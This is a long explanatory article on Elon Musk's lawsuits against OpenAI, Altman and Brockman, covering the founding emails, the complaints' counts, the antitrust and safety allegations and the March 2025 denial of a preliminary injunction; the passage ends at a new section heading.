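# Musk v. Altman: the federal lawsuit of August 2024, its November 2024 amendment and the injunction ruling

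## OpenAI's nonprofit origins and Musk's first lawsuit

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, accused the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of taking his donations for a nonprofit and then turning it into a business. He sued in federal court in Northern California in August 2024 and lost at trial on 18 May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026).

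### A charity with companies beneath it

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened an earlier suit in state court, includes the certificate of incorporation as an attachment. The certificate's third article limits the corporation to charitable and educational purposes, particularly funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The results are meant to benefit everyone, and to that end OpenAI "will seek to open source technology", meaning publish it for anyone to use, "when applicable". The fifth article says the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes. None of it may pass to directors, officers or other private persons, and if the corporation dissolves, any remaining property goes to another charity or to a government.

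The ban on private gain is unconditional, but the words "seek" and "when applicable" in the open-source clause leave the board considerable discretion.

By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a human across a wide range of tasks. On 19 September 2018 OpenAI formed a limited partnership, OpenAI, L.P., and on 11 March 2019 it announced the partnership as a "capped-profit" company, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. The nonprofit owned the general partner, which managed the partnership, so the nonprofit's board stayed in control. OpenAI warned prospective investors that its mission took priority over profit and that they would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

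In *Verified First Amended Complaint*, the November complaint in the federal case, Musk and Zilis (2024) alleged that the nonprofit then transferred most of its intellectual property to the for-profit partnership in 2019 and 2020, along with most of its staff. (Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI adviser, joined Musk as a plaintiff.) They also pointed out that the nonprofit's 2022 tax return showed revenue of $44,485, while OpenAI as a whole reportedly took in $1.6 billion a year later. This comparison is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a charity that runs its business through subsidiaries will show little revenue of its own even if no one has misused its assets.

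Microsoft's role grew over the same years. Musk and Zilis traced it to September 2016, when Altman arranged to buy computing power from Microsoft at a discount, and they alleged that an agreement of 22 July 2019 made Microsoft the exclusive supplier. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 language model exclusively to Microsoft, and by early 2024 *Elon Musk sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman for breach of contract* (Goldman and Fung, 2024) put the partnership at $13 billion. The licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, a decision with large financial consequences. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Four days later he was back as chief executive, and three of the directors were leaving. Musk took this as proof that Altman and Microsoft had captured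 the board.

A plan to convert OpenAI fully into a for-profit enterprise emerged in 2024. Musk and Zilis alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had hired investment banks to negotiate the size of Microsoft's stake and had set a two-year deadline. The capped-profit arrangement had left a charity in charge, at least on paper, but a full conversion could end that control.

### The emails of 2015 to 2018

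Gonzalez Rogers noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that no contract or deed of gift records the terms on which Musk gave OpenAI money. The dispute over what the founders agreed has therefore always been about their emails. Both sides quote the same correspondence but start and stop their quotations in different places.

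On 25 May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. He suggested a lab whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would get start-up-style pay. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller proposal for a lab that would begin with seven to ten people and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

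Musk's case relies heavily on those three words, but they may be limited evidence, since he was agreeing to a plan for an organisation that did not yet exist. On 20 November of the same year, he told Altman that the structure did not seem optimal and that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American business corporation). OpenAI (2024) published that email in December 2024, in a timeline titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk had left it out of his state-court complaint.

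Funding became a pressing issue in 2017. On 12 July OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and Brockman that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though reaching AGI might require less than $10 billion of hardware in total. The next day Brockman told Zilis, who was acting as a liaison with Musk, that Musk now thought the nonprofit form "may not be the right one". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. This is Brockman's summary of a conversation, but Musk's own messages support this account. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions with the comment "Maybe another reason to change course." When OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 in August, he called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

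Six weeks of bargaining followed over who would own and run the new company. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the chief executive role. On 15 September, at Musk's direction, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI quotes, without its context, Musk's remark that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". His sentence continues "but this will change quickly", and he went on to sketch a sixteen-seat board on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

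Sutskever and Brockman were still worried, and on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk answered the same afternoon, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would give no more money until they had firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool providing free funding for a start-up. He added that he was withdrawing the terms they had been discussing. Altman wrote back, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

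In his first complaint, Musk described himself as a donor who resisted a push by Brockman and others to make OpenAI for-profit and received a promise in return. He did not mention the terms he had been seeking for himself. OpenAI says he left the negotiations when he could not get control. Both accounts can be true. Whatever his motives, Musk did make further funding depend on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, and Altman did reassure him. But Musk's warning in September 2017 could hardly have placed a condition on money he had already donated.

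By 31 January 2018 Musk was telling the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Soon afterwards he endorsed a suggestion that it attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". His lawyers later said he had briefly toyed with this idea as a way to solve the funding problem while keeping the mission intact. He resigned from the board on 21 February 2018. OpenAI says that at a farewell meeting he told the staff to pursue their own route to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit partnership. Musk asked only that it state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI maintains that it offered him equity more than once and he declined.

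Musk's first complaint, filed on 29 February 2024, made some of these emails public. Five days later, in a post signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues, OpenAI (2024) released its own selection as evidence that Musk had agreed that a for-profit was necessary and had left when he could not run it. The emails show that he wanted a for-profit on terms he liked, but not that he consented to the one Altman went on to build. An exchange about openness is more awkward for him. When Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that OpenAI need not share its science, Musk replied "Yup".

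### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

Even if OpenAI violated its founding purpose, whether Musk had the right to sue depends on the law of charities.

A charitable trust is property given for a charitable purpose, and whoever holds it is legally bound to use it for that purpose. The settlor is the person whose gift creates the trust. A trust differs from a conditional gift, which the recipient forfeits if the condition fails. When someone breaches a charitable trust, the usual aim is to return the property to its purpose, not simply to refund the donor. Gonzalez Rogers noted that California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust where they can.

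A charity's duties are difficult to enforce because it exists for the public at large, and no member of the public has a larger stake than any other. A private trust, by contrast, has named beneficiaries who will complain if the trustee misbehaves. The law therefore restricts standing, the right of a particular person to bring a particular claim. The state attorney general is first among those who can sue. For self-dealing by a nonprofit's directors, the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed the others who can sue under California law: the corporation itself, a member suing in its name, a director, an officer, or a person whom the attorney general has authorised. The list does not include donors, and everyone on it must bring the attorney general into the case.

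For breach of a charitable trust more generally, the rule on who may sue is slightly broader, since a person with an interest in the charity's assets may also sue. American law has shifted on whether a settlor qualifies. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars and judges, excluded settlors in its second edition but allows them to sue in its third. The older rule has some merit, because a charity that any disappointed donor could sue might spend its money on lawyers. But under that rule, a real breach may go unchallenged if the attorney general does nothing.

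An outsider might also try a derivative claim, which an individual brings on behalf of an organisation for harm done to it. Shareholders use such claims against company directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the role falls to its members, if it has any. OpenAI's 2015 certificate provided that it would have none, but Musk and Zilis alleged that each had once been a member. By 2024 Musk also held no office at OpenAI, and in his first lawsuit he claimed instead that OpenAI had broken a contract with him personally.

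### The state-court suit of February 2024

Musk filed his first lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024, against Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a contract in 2015, which he called the "Founding Agreement". Under it, he said, the lab would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, and would be open source except where safety justified withholding something. He could not produce a document of that name. He relied instead on the certificate of incorporation and on emails, especially one that said "Agree on all", and argued that he had given money, advice and help with recruiting in return.

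Musk alleged that the breach came in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, kept its design secret, charged for access and licensed the model to Microsoft, which later obtained an observer's seat on the nonprofit's board. Musk also argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, and he asked the court to declare this. He cited exam results and a paper by Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" does not help his argument. He also quoted the definition of AGI on OpenAI's website, but GPT-4 was far from being a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, as that definition requires.

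Besides breach of contract, Musk brought four other claims. One was promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which a court can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on even without a contract. The others were breach of fiduciary duty, unfair business practices, and a demand for an accounting of how OpenAI had used donated money. He did not claim breach of charitable trust. He sought orders requiring OpenAI to publish its research and forbidding it to use the nonprofit's assets for private benefit, along with repayment and damages that he promised to give to charity.

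Musk's best argument did not depend on the Founding Agreement. If OpenAI's conduct was lawful, he argued, clever investors would set up their start-ups as charities, fund the research with tax-deductible donations, and move the technology into a for-profit company once it worked. He estimated that the tax system would refund such an investor about half of every dollar donated. This is a serious worry, but it concerns taxpayers and the public, whose interests the attorney general is supposed to represent, so it fits poorly in a private contract claim.

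OpenAI's lawyers responded on 6 March in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), formally a request for a dedicated judge. "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk", they wrote. They argued that the certificate and the emails contained no promises to him, and that GPT-4 was not AGI. They also said Musk had supported a for-profit so long as he controlled it, and was now suing to benefit his own AI company. They added that he had nowhere alleged that his early donations depended on a specific business plan. This was slightly overstated, because Musk did allege in his estoppel claim that he gave on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. But he had no document that set out this condition, and the certificate he relied on was weaker than the agreement he said it recorded. The certificate committed OpenAI to "seek" to open-source its technology "when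 applicable", while the agreement he described allowed an exception only for safety.

Musk's lawyers withdrew the first lawsuit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request for dismissal, so no judge ruled on its claims. *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (Scarcella, 2024) reported that they gave no reason. The timing suggests that they expected to lose, though nobody on Musk's side said so. According to *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (Bloomberg Law, 2024), they withdrew it without prejudice, which left Musk free to sue again. He did so in federal court less than eight weeks later.

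## The complaints of August and November 2024

### The 15 counts of August

Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024 as the only plaintiff, against Altman, Brockman and 22 OpenAI entities. In his state-court suit he had alleged a broken agreement, but here he alleged deceit from the start. He called Altman's talk of a nonprofit "the hook for Altman's long con" and said Altman used it to get start-up money, scientists and Musk's name before moving the technology into companies in which Altman and Microsoft held large interests.

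Musk alleged fraud in three of the 15 counts and racketeering in two. Four concern contracts: breach of an express contract, breach of one implied by conduct, breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts, and interference with a contract. One is for unjust enrichment, a doctrine that lets a court take back a benefit unfairly kept, even if there is no contract. Three are for false advertising or unfair competition, and one is for helping others breach a fiduciary duty. In the last count, Musk asked the court to declare the parties' rights.

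Musk first pleaded breach of charitable trust in the November complaint, as Count XX of 26. The claim later became the centre of the case.

### Fraud and racketeering

A broken promise is not in itself fraud, so Musk had to show that Altman and Brockman did not intend to keep their promises when they made them, and that he gave money because he believed them.

In the November complaint, Musk and Zilis relied mainly on what followed the reassurances of September 2017. In January 2018 Altman proposed that OpenAI raise money by selling its own cryptocurrency. By 11 February, they alleged, he and Brockman had agreed to find a structure for selling equity, and on 25 March Altman proposed one with a "fixed maximum return". Although the timing is suggestive, six months is long enough for people to change their minds, particularly when their largest donor has just left the board. The plaintiffs pleaded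 the February agreement only "on information and belief", meaning they believed it but had no direct knowledge of it.

Their evidence of bad faith in 2015 is weaker. Brockman had written that presenting OpenAI as a neutral group was "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". They treated this as close to a confession, but the nonprofit was supposed to become a leading research institution.

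The racketeering counts rest on the same facts. RICO, the US racketeering statute, lets private parties sue over a pattern of crimes and recover three times their losses, plus legal fees. The plaintiff must show that the defendants conducted the affairs of an "enterprise" through at least two related crimes from a list in the statute. That list includes wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to carry out a scheme to defraud.

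In the November version, the plaintiffs argued that Altman and Brockman used the wires each time they emailed Musk false promises, and that Musk's subsequent bank transfers used the wires again. They argued that OpenAI, Inc. was the enterprise, and that the defendants ran it for their own profit while continuing to advertise it as a charity. The plaintiffs dated the pattern of wire fraud from at least March 2015, some months before OpenAI, Inc. existed. They also added two theories that Musk had not pleaded in August: that the defendants invested the proceeds of racketeering in the enterprise, and that they used racketeering to gain control of it.

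On this theory the defendants captured the charity, so the racketeering counts do not name it as a defendant. The fraud counts do name it, which fits awkwardly with that theory. The alleged pattern of racketeering is also questionable, because many emails to one donor about one organisation look more like a single fraud than a series of crimes. The plaintiffs mentioned other donors, including the investor Peter Thiel and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but did not describe a false promise made specifically to either of them.

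### How much Musk gave, and when

The racketeering count contains a table of 53 payments from Musk, running from 27 May 2016 to 14 September 2020 and adding up to $44,563,500. On 20 September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, and Altman's reassurance followed. Payments before that date come to $34,103,500, and payments after it come to $10,460,000. (In the November fraud count, the plaintiffs gave the later sum as $10,275,000.)

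Even if Altman lied in September 2017, less than a quarter of the money could have come from that lie. To recover the rest as the proceeds of fraud, Musk needed to prove an earlier lie.

From March 2018, the payments in the table are all exactly $290,000, one a month. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in a later order, published by FindLaw, that Musk had paid $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space between September 2016 and September 2020, the month the table ends. The payments after the reassurances were therefore probably mostly rent. But the plaintiffs described the rent as a contribution on top of the $10,275,000, so they may have counted it twice.

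Reports of the 2026 trial give a lower total of $38 million. This was the figure in the evidence the parties assembled before trial, and Gonzalez Rogers used it in the same order. Musk then used it himself, telling the jury, "I gave them $38 million of essentially free funding", according to Michigan Public (2026). The $38 million includes the rent, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reported, so leaving out the rent does not explain the difference.

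It is unclear what accounts for the missing $6.5 million or so. The most likely source is three entries dated 1 January 2017, one for $16,028,500. That day was a Sunday and a public holiday, so the entries may be bookkeeping totals that overlap with other rows.

Musk was a major donor by either figure. He put his share at roughly 60 per cent of OpenAI's early funding, according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*. He also gave far less than he had pledged or claimed. OpenAI's launch announcement had him committing as much as $1 billion over time, and in 2023 he claimed to have given $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

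Musk first gave to OpenAI through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and can only recommend where it goes next, which could complicate a claim that Musk himself gave it to OpenAI on conditions.

### OpenAI's reply

On 8 October 2024 Altman and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the August complaint. They called the complaint the latest move in Musk's "increasingly blusterous campaign to harass OpenAI for his own competitive advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI fires back at Musk over altruism versus greed lawsuit* (2024). *Altman Fires Back At Musk In Suit Over OpenAI's Purpose* (Mealey's, 2024) reported that they also called his claims "preposterous", "hyperbolic" and "incoherent".

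Musk had a competing company, and his motives affect how far to trust his account of events. But a competitor can still have a good claim, so the charge of harassment does little to rebut the allegation that a charity's assets had gone to private owners. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide the motion, because Musk replaced the complaint about five weeks later.

### What changed in November

The plaintiffs gave three reasons for the new filing. They said that OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit, which Musk had only anticipated in August, was now "in full swing". They also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund competitors, and that OpenAI's safety practices had gone from "shambolic" to "affirmatively harmful".

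| | August complaint | November complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | Musk | Musk, Zilis, xAI |
| Defendants | Altman, Brockman, 22 OpenAI entities | Altman, Brockman, 21 OpenAI entities, Microsoft, Hoffman, Templeton; California's attorney general joined for one count |
| Contract and unjust enrichment | 5 counts | 5 counts |
| Fraud | 3 | 3 |
| RICO | 2 | 2 |
| False advertising and unfair competition | 3 | 3 |
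| Charitable trust and fiduciary duty | 1 | 5 |
| Antitrust | none | 8 |
| Declaration of rights | 1 | none |
| Total | 15 | 26 |

Each new party addressed a weakness in the case. Antitrust law protects competition, so a disappointed donor is poorly placed to invoke it. xAI, the AI company Musk had founded, could claim to compete with OpenAI for customers, staff, computing power and investors. But its presence also made it easier for OpenAI to argue its point about competitive advantage.

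Zilis was a plaintiff because of the derivative claims, which she and Musk brought on behalf of OpenAI, Inc. They argued that the bylaws made directors members of the nonprofit, and that a member could sue over any transaction that took place at least partly during their membership. Musk's membership ended on 21 February 2018, and Zilis's ran from 11 March 2019 to 23 March 2023. The alleged agreement of 11 February 2018 is therefore important because it links the later for-profit structure to Musk's last ten days as a member. The complaint alleges this agreement on information and belief.

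The dates are also a problem for the self-dealing claims. The plaintiffs listed deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman had invested, including a $51 million chip order from Rain AI in 2019 and a payments contract with Stripe in March 2023. Their most striking example was a May 2024 licensing deal with Reddit, which they said raised the value of Altman's stake by $69 million. But Zilis had left more than a year earlier, so the Reddit deal falls outside both periods of membership.

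Musk's August complaint discussed Microsoft, but the company became a defendant only in the November amendment. The plaintiffs accused it of antitrust violations, racketeering, interfering with Musk's contract, and helping Altman and Brockman breach their duties. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who had been its observer on OpenAI's board, each faced only two counts. One concerned the overlap between the companies' boards, and the other was a general claim of unfair competition covering Musk's donations, tax, merger filings and copyright.

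The plaintiffs named Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant but did not accuse him of anything. The self-dealing claim could not go ahead without him, and he had not agreed to their request to join them, so they added him as an "involuntary plaintiff, joined as defendant" for that count alone.

The charitable trust count takes up about two pages of a filing more than 100 pages long. Musk brought it alone, against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, Inc. He alleged that his donations had created a trust, that he was its settlor, and that the defendants had breached its terms. He mostly referred back to the contract count for the terms and the breaches, so the two claims depend on much of the same correspondence.

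That correspondence is an odd basis for a contract. Musk listed 11 terms, drawn from emails, the certificate of incorporation, a filing with the state of California and OpenAI's charter. Some of the wording comes from an email Altman sent in March 2019, after most of Musk's money had arrived. One term covers a capped for-profit "if subsequently agreed to by the parties", but Musk admits that they never agreed. A trust claim avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on the purpose for which Musk gave the money and does not require a complete bargain.

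The plaintiffs also argued that the cap on investors' profits gave the charity almost nothing. They alleged that OpenAI had raised $21.9 billion, so with a cap of 100 times the investment, it would have to earn about $2.2 trillion in profit before the nonprofit received more than a nominal 2%. They assumed that every investor had a 100-fold cap, but OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected lower caps in later rounds. Even with a much lower cap, the charity would have waited a long time for a larger share.

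The plaintiffs asked for damages (tripled under the antitrust and racketeering laws), punitive damages, an accounting, and an injunction. They also asked the court to enforce the alleged contract, cancel agreements contrary to OpenAI's charitable purposes, and impose a constructive trust, under which the defendants would hold their gains for whoever was rightfully entitled to them.

Money recovered on the derivative claims would go to OpenAI, Inc., but in the charitable trust count Musk sought damages for himself. In the state-court suit he had promised to give any damages to charity. The November list of remedies contains no such promise, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the money belonged to a charity all along.

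### The antitrust case

Musk and xAI brought eight antitrust counts against OpenAI and Microsoft, five under federal law and three under California's. They defined the market as generative AI models and platforms sold worldwide, except in countries such as China that restrict the internet. Its products included ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's own Grok. They argued that new companies would struggle to enter this market because training models is expensive and a popular product improves by learning from its users.

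They then alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft together held about 69% of this market at the end of 2023, and that the next largest competitor, Amazon Web Services, held 8%. Amazon's rank is strange because their list of leading products includes nothing from Amazon. The percentages may well describe a different market, such as sales of AI platforms to businesses, in which case they are weak evidence about chatbots.

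Adding the two companies' shares together also conflicts with two of the plaintiffs' other claims. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had in effect merged, writing that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft", but a conspiracy requires separate parties and the board-overlap claim requires competitors. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories in the alternative, though they eventually have to prove one of them.

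The most serious new allegation concerned OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024. The plaintiffs alleged that Altman, with Microsoft's encouragement, let investors take part only if they agreed not to back competitors, and singled out xAI. They called this a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to cut a rival off from suppliers, customers or funders. Their evidence was a *Financial Times* article of 3 October, which said that OpenAI had "asked" investors to avoid rivals and had made clear it expected exclusivity. A request is weaker than the condition the plaintiffs alleged, and Altman later denied that there was any such condition. The plaintiffs did not name any investor who had turned xAI down.

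xAI also complained that Microsoft's exclusive licence and computing deals kept it from licensing OpenAI's technology or buying computing from Microsoft on comparable terms. Although exclusive contracts can shut rivals out, these had at most made competing more expensive for xAI, which had built its own models and computing infrastructure.

The plaintiffs alleged that Microsoft sold computing to OpenAI below cost and that both companies sold AI to the public below cost. OpenAI had spent $7.9 million on computing in 2017, but the plaintiffs alleged that it spent less than $230,000 on all Microsoft products in the two and a half years after Microsoft's 2019 investment. An investment made partly in computing credit could also produce such a low figure. The plaintiffs also pointed out that OpenAI was on course to lose $5 billion in 2024 while charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Smaller rivals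 would find it hard to match losses on that scale, but fast-growing start-ups often lose money, and customers benefit from the low prices while they last.

The last part of the case concerned interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies. Hoffman had been a Microsoft director since 2017 and stayed on OpenAI's board until March 2023. Templeton held Microsoft's non-voting seat on OpenAI's board from about 29 November 2023 to 9 July 2024. The plaintiffs argued that both gave Microsoft access to a competitor's confidential information. Both had left OpenAI's board by the time the plaintiffs sued.

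### The safety allegations

The safety allegations come mostly from press reports and the public statements of former staff. The plaintiffs alleged that in May 2024 OpenAI gave its safety teams nine days to test GPT-4o, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, because executives wanted to release it before a Google event on 14 May. The teams reportedly "pleaded" for more time. OpenAI released the model on 13 May, and the plaintiffs said it later turned out to exceed the company's risk threshold for persuasion.

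The plaintiffs made a similar allegation about o1, a model released in September 2024. Altman had reportedly rushed its release before testing was complete to impress investors. OpenAI had rated o1 a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the highest rating it had yet published. The rating alone does not show a breach, since OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release models rated medium. The claim of unfinished testing is more damaging, if true.

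The plaintiffs also listed staff who had left, and alleged that most seemed to have resigned in protest. This is well supported for some of them, such as Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. But the allegation is a guess for others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, because the plaintiffs gave no reason for her departure.

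No count is for unsafe AI as such, so these facts had to support some other claim. In the contract count, Musk used them to argue that OpenAI broke an alleged promise, taken from Altman's email of June 2015, that safety would be "a first-class requirement". He also used them to answer in advance the likely defence that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret because publishing it would be dangerous. He argued that if the technology was that dangerous, rushing it to market broke the promise about safety.

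In the false-advertising counts, Musk and xAI compared OpenAI's conduct with its public statements. Some of these, such as "Safety has always been central to our work", are too vague to prove false, but nine days of testing would be relevant evidence against more specific ones like "We cautiously and gradually release new AI systems". Because the federal statute protects commercial interests, the plaintiffs also had to argue that customers chose ChatGPT over Grok because they believed it was safer, but they identified no customer who had done so.

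## The injunction motion and the ruling of March 2025

On 29 November 2024, fifteen days after filing the November complaint, Musk's lawyers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids conduct while a lawsuit is still undecided. Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, relied only on claims that they thought the public record was enough to prove. They asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop the defendants from:

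1. making or enforcing agreements with investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors;
2. sharing directors, or benefiting from confidential information gained through the earlier board overlaps;
3. converting OpenAI, Inc. into a for-profit, or transferring its material assets;
4. having OpenAI, Inc. do business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

The requests were broad, covering any action "tending to have the effect of" these things. By the lawyers' own account, the ban on self-dealing would also have stopped OpenAI's for-profit companies from accepting new funding. Tong and Nair (2025), in *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*, reported that OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024, and a further round of up to $40 billion under discussion, depended on a restructuring that removed the nonprofit's control.

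### The legal test

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, that the balance of hardships favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a court could not remedy it later, typically by awarding money.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also uses a "sliding scale", which lets a strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker one on another. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in his favour, but he must also show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction would benefit the public.

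Musk's lawyers said they met either version of the test. Their most practical argument was that a conversion would be hard to undo once new investors had put money in. They cited the collapse of Sunwest Management, a $1.2 billion business with about 1,200 investors, which a federal court in Oregon spent nearly ten years and $155 million unwinding. The comparison is loose, because Sunwest had failed and OpenAI had not. But investors had just valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and a restructuring of that size would have been difficult to reverse.

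### The federal agencies' filing

On 10 January 2025 the government submitted its views on the antitrust law involved. Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), welcomed the filing. He wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that after a "multi-year war" against Musk the commission was at last "defending the interests of an American citizen". The statement's heading described the filing as "Supporting Elon Musk".

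In their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission sided with Musk on several points of law but took no position on his factual allegations or on whether he should get his injunction.

The plaintiffs argued that a director's resignation does not by itself end a claim over board overlaps. They relied on *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 case that the Ninth Circuit heard even though a director had resigned and sworn to avoid such positions in future. They added that a company may keep a competitor's confidential information long after its director has left, and that a claim survives if the plaintiff properly alleges either that the overlap is likely to recur or that such information is causing continuing harm. They also argued that a board observer can count as a director in some circumstances, which mattered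 because Templeton was a non-voting observer.

The agencies wrote that an agreement to boycott can be tacit, and that a company accused of organising a boycott cannot defend itself by showing that the victim found supplies elsewhere. They also suggested that board overlaps might breach California's unfair competition law by breaching the federal law that the FTC enforces. Ferguson would have left that argument out because the FTC had no direct interest in how a court read a California statute.

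### The hearing of 4 February 2025

Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion in Oakland three weeks later than planned, after Toberoff lost his house in the Pacific Palisades wildfire. According to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025), she began by asking when Toberoff would be ready for trial, because she did not grant injunctions without knowing "what the endgame is". She had last granted one in 2020, in Epic Games' case against Apple, but only in part and with a trial within eight months. She said the order Musk wanted "would effectively have me running the business".

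The judge doubted the claim of irreparable harm ("I have billionaires versus billionaires here") and the antitrust claims, though she thought the state-law claims were probably plausible. She wondered why Musk had given $45 million on a handshake. Toberoff answered that Musk and Altman had been very close and that the relationship was "built on trust" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped*).

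Still, the judge said, "It is plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true," and added that he would have to take the stand. She also ordered OpenAI to produce a sworn statement from Altman by the end of the week about the alleged investor boycott.

### The investor boycott

Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, denied the entire motion on 4 March 2025 in a 16-page order. She first removed Musk from the boycott claim because he had shown no antitrust injury of his own. If anyone had lost investors, it was xAI. At the hearing she had warned Toberoff that treating Musk and xAI as the same was "quite dangerous for your client", since it could expose Musk to liability in other lawsuits. Toberoff dropped the idea, and xAI had to make the boycott argument alone.

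Courts condemn some boycotts without examining their effect on the market, but only where competitors have agreed with one another. In a classic boycott, the competitors who start it make the agreement, so xAI had to show one between OpenAI and Microsoft. In a "hub-and-spoke" boycott, one dominant company pressures businesses at another level of the supply chain, which here would be the investors, and those businesses agree among themselves.

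xAI's lawyers argued that no investor would have given up the chance to back OpenAI's competitors unless all the others did too, so there must have been an agreement. This is not very persuasive. By the lawyers' own account the October round was oversubscribed, and an investor might well have accepted exclusivity just to get a place in it, whatever the others did.

Gonzalez Rogers found no direct evidence of an agreement of either type. xAI relied on articles from the *Financial Times*, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. A judge may consider hearsay at this stage, but she gave the articles little weight. They mentioned Microsoft only in passing, as an investor in OpenAI. xAI later added several declarations, including one from its chief financial officer, who said an OpenAI investor had told him it would not fund xAI because of the restriction. The judge disregarded these as late and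 said they would not have changed the result. xAI admitted that it could not produce a declaration from any investor.

Altman swore that he had told no investor in the October round that they could take part only if they avoided OpenAI's competitors. Some investors were to have continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. This is a reasonable precaution, and xAI did not rebut the explanation. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with an account quoted in the motion, in which OpenAI offered investors an allocation but wanted them closely involved "so you can't commit to our competitors". Gonzalez Rogers said she was not deciding who was right.

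xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. The agencies had said that finding money elsewhere does not excuse a boycott, but she used the figure for a different purpose, to show that xAI was not suffering irreparable harm.

### The overlapping boards

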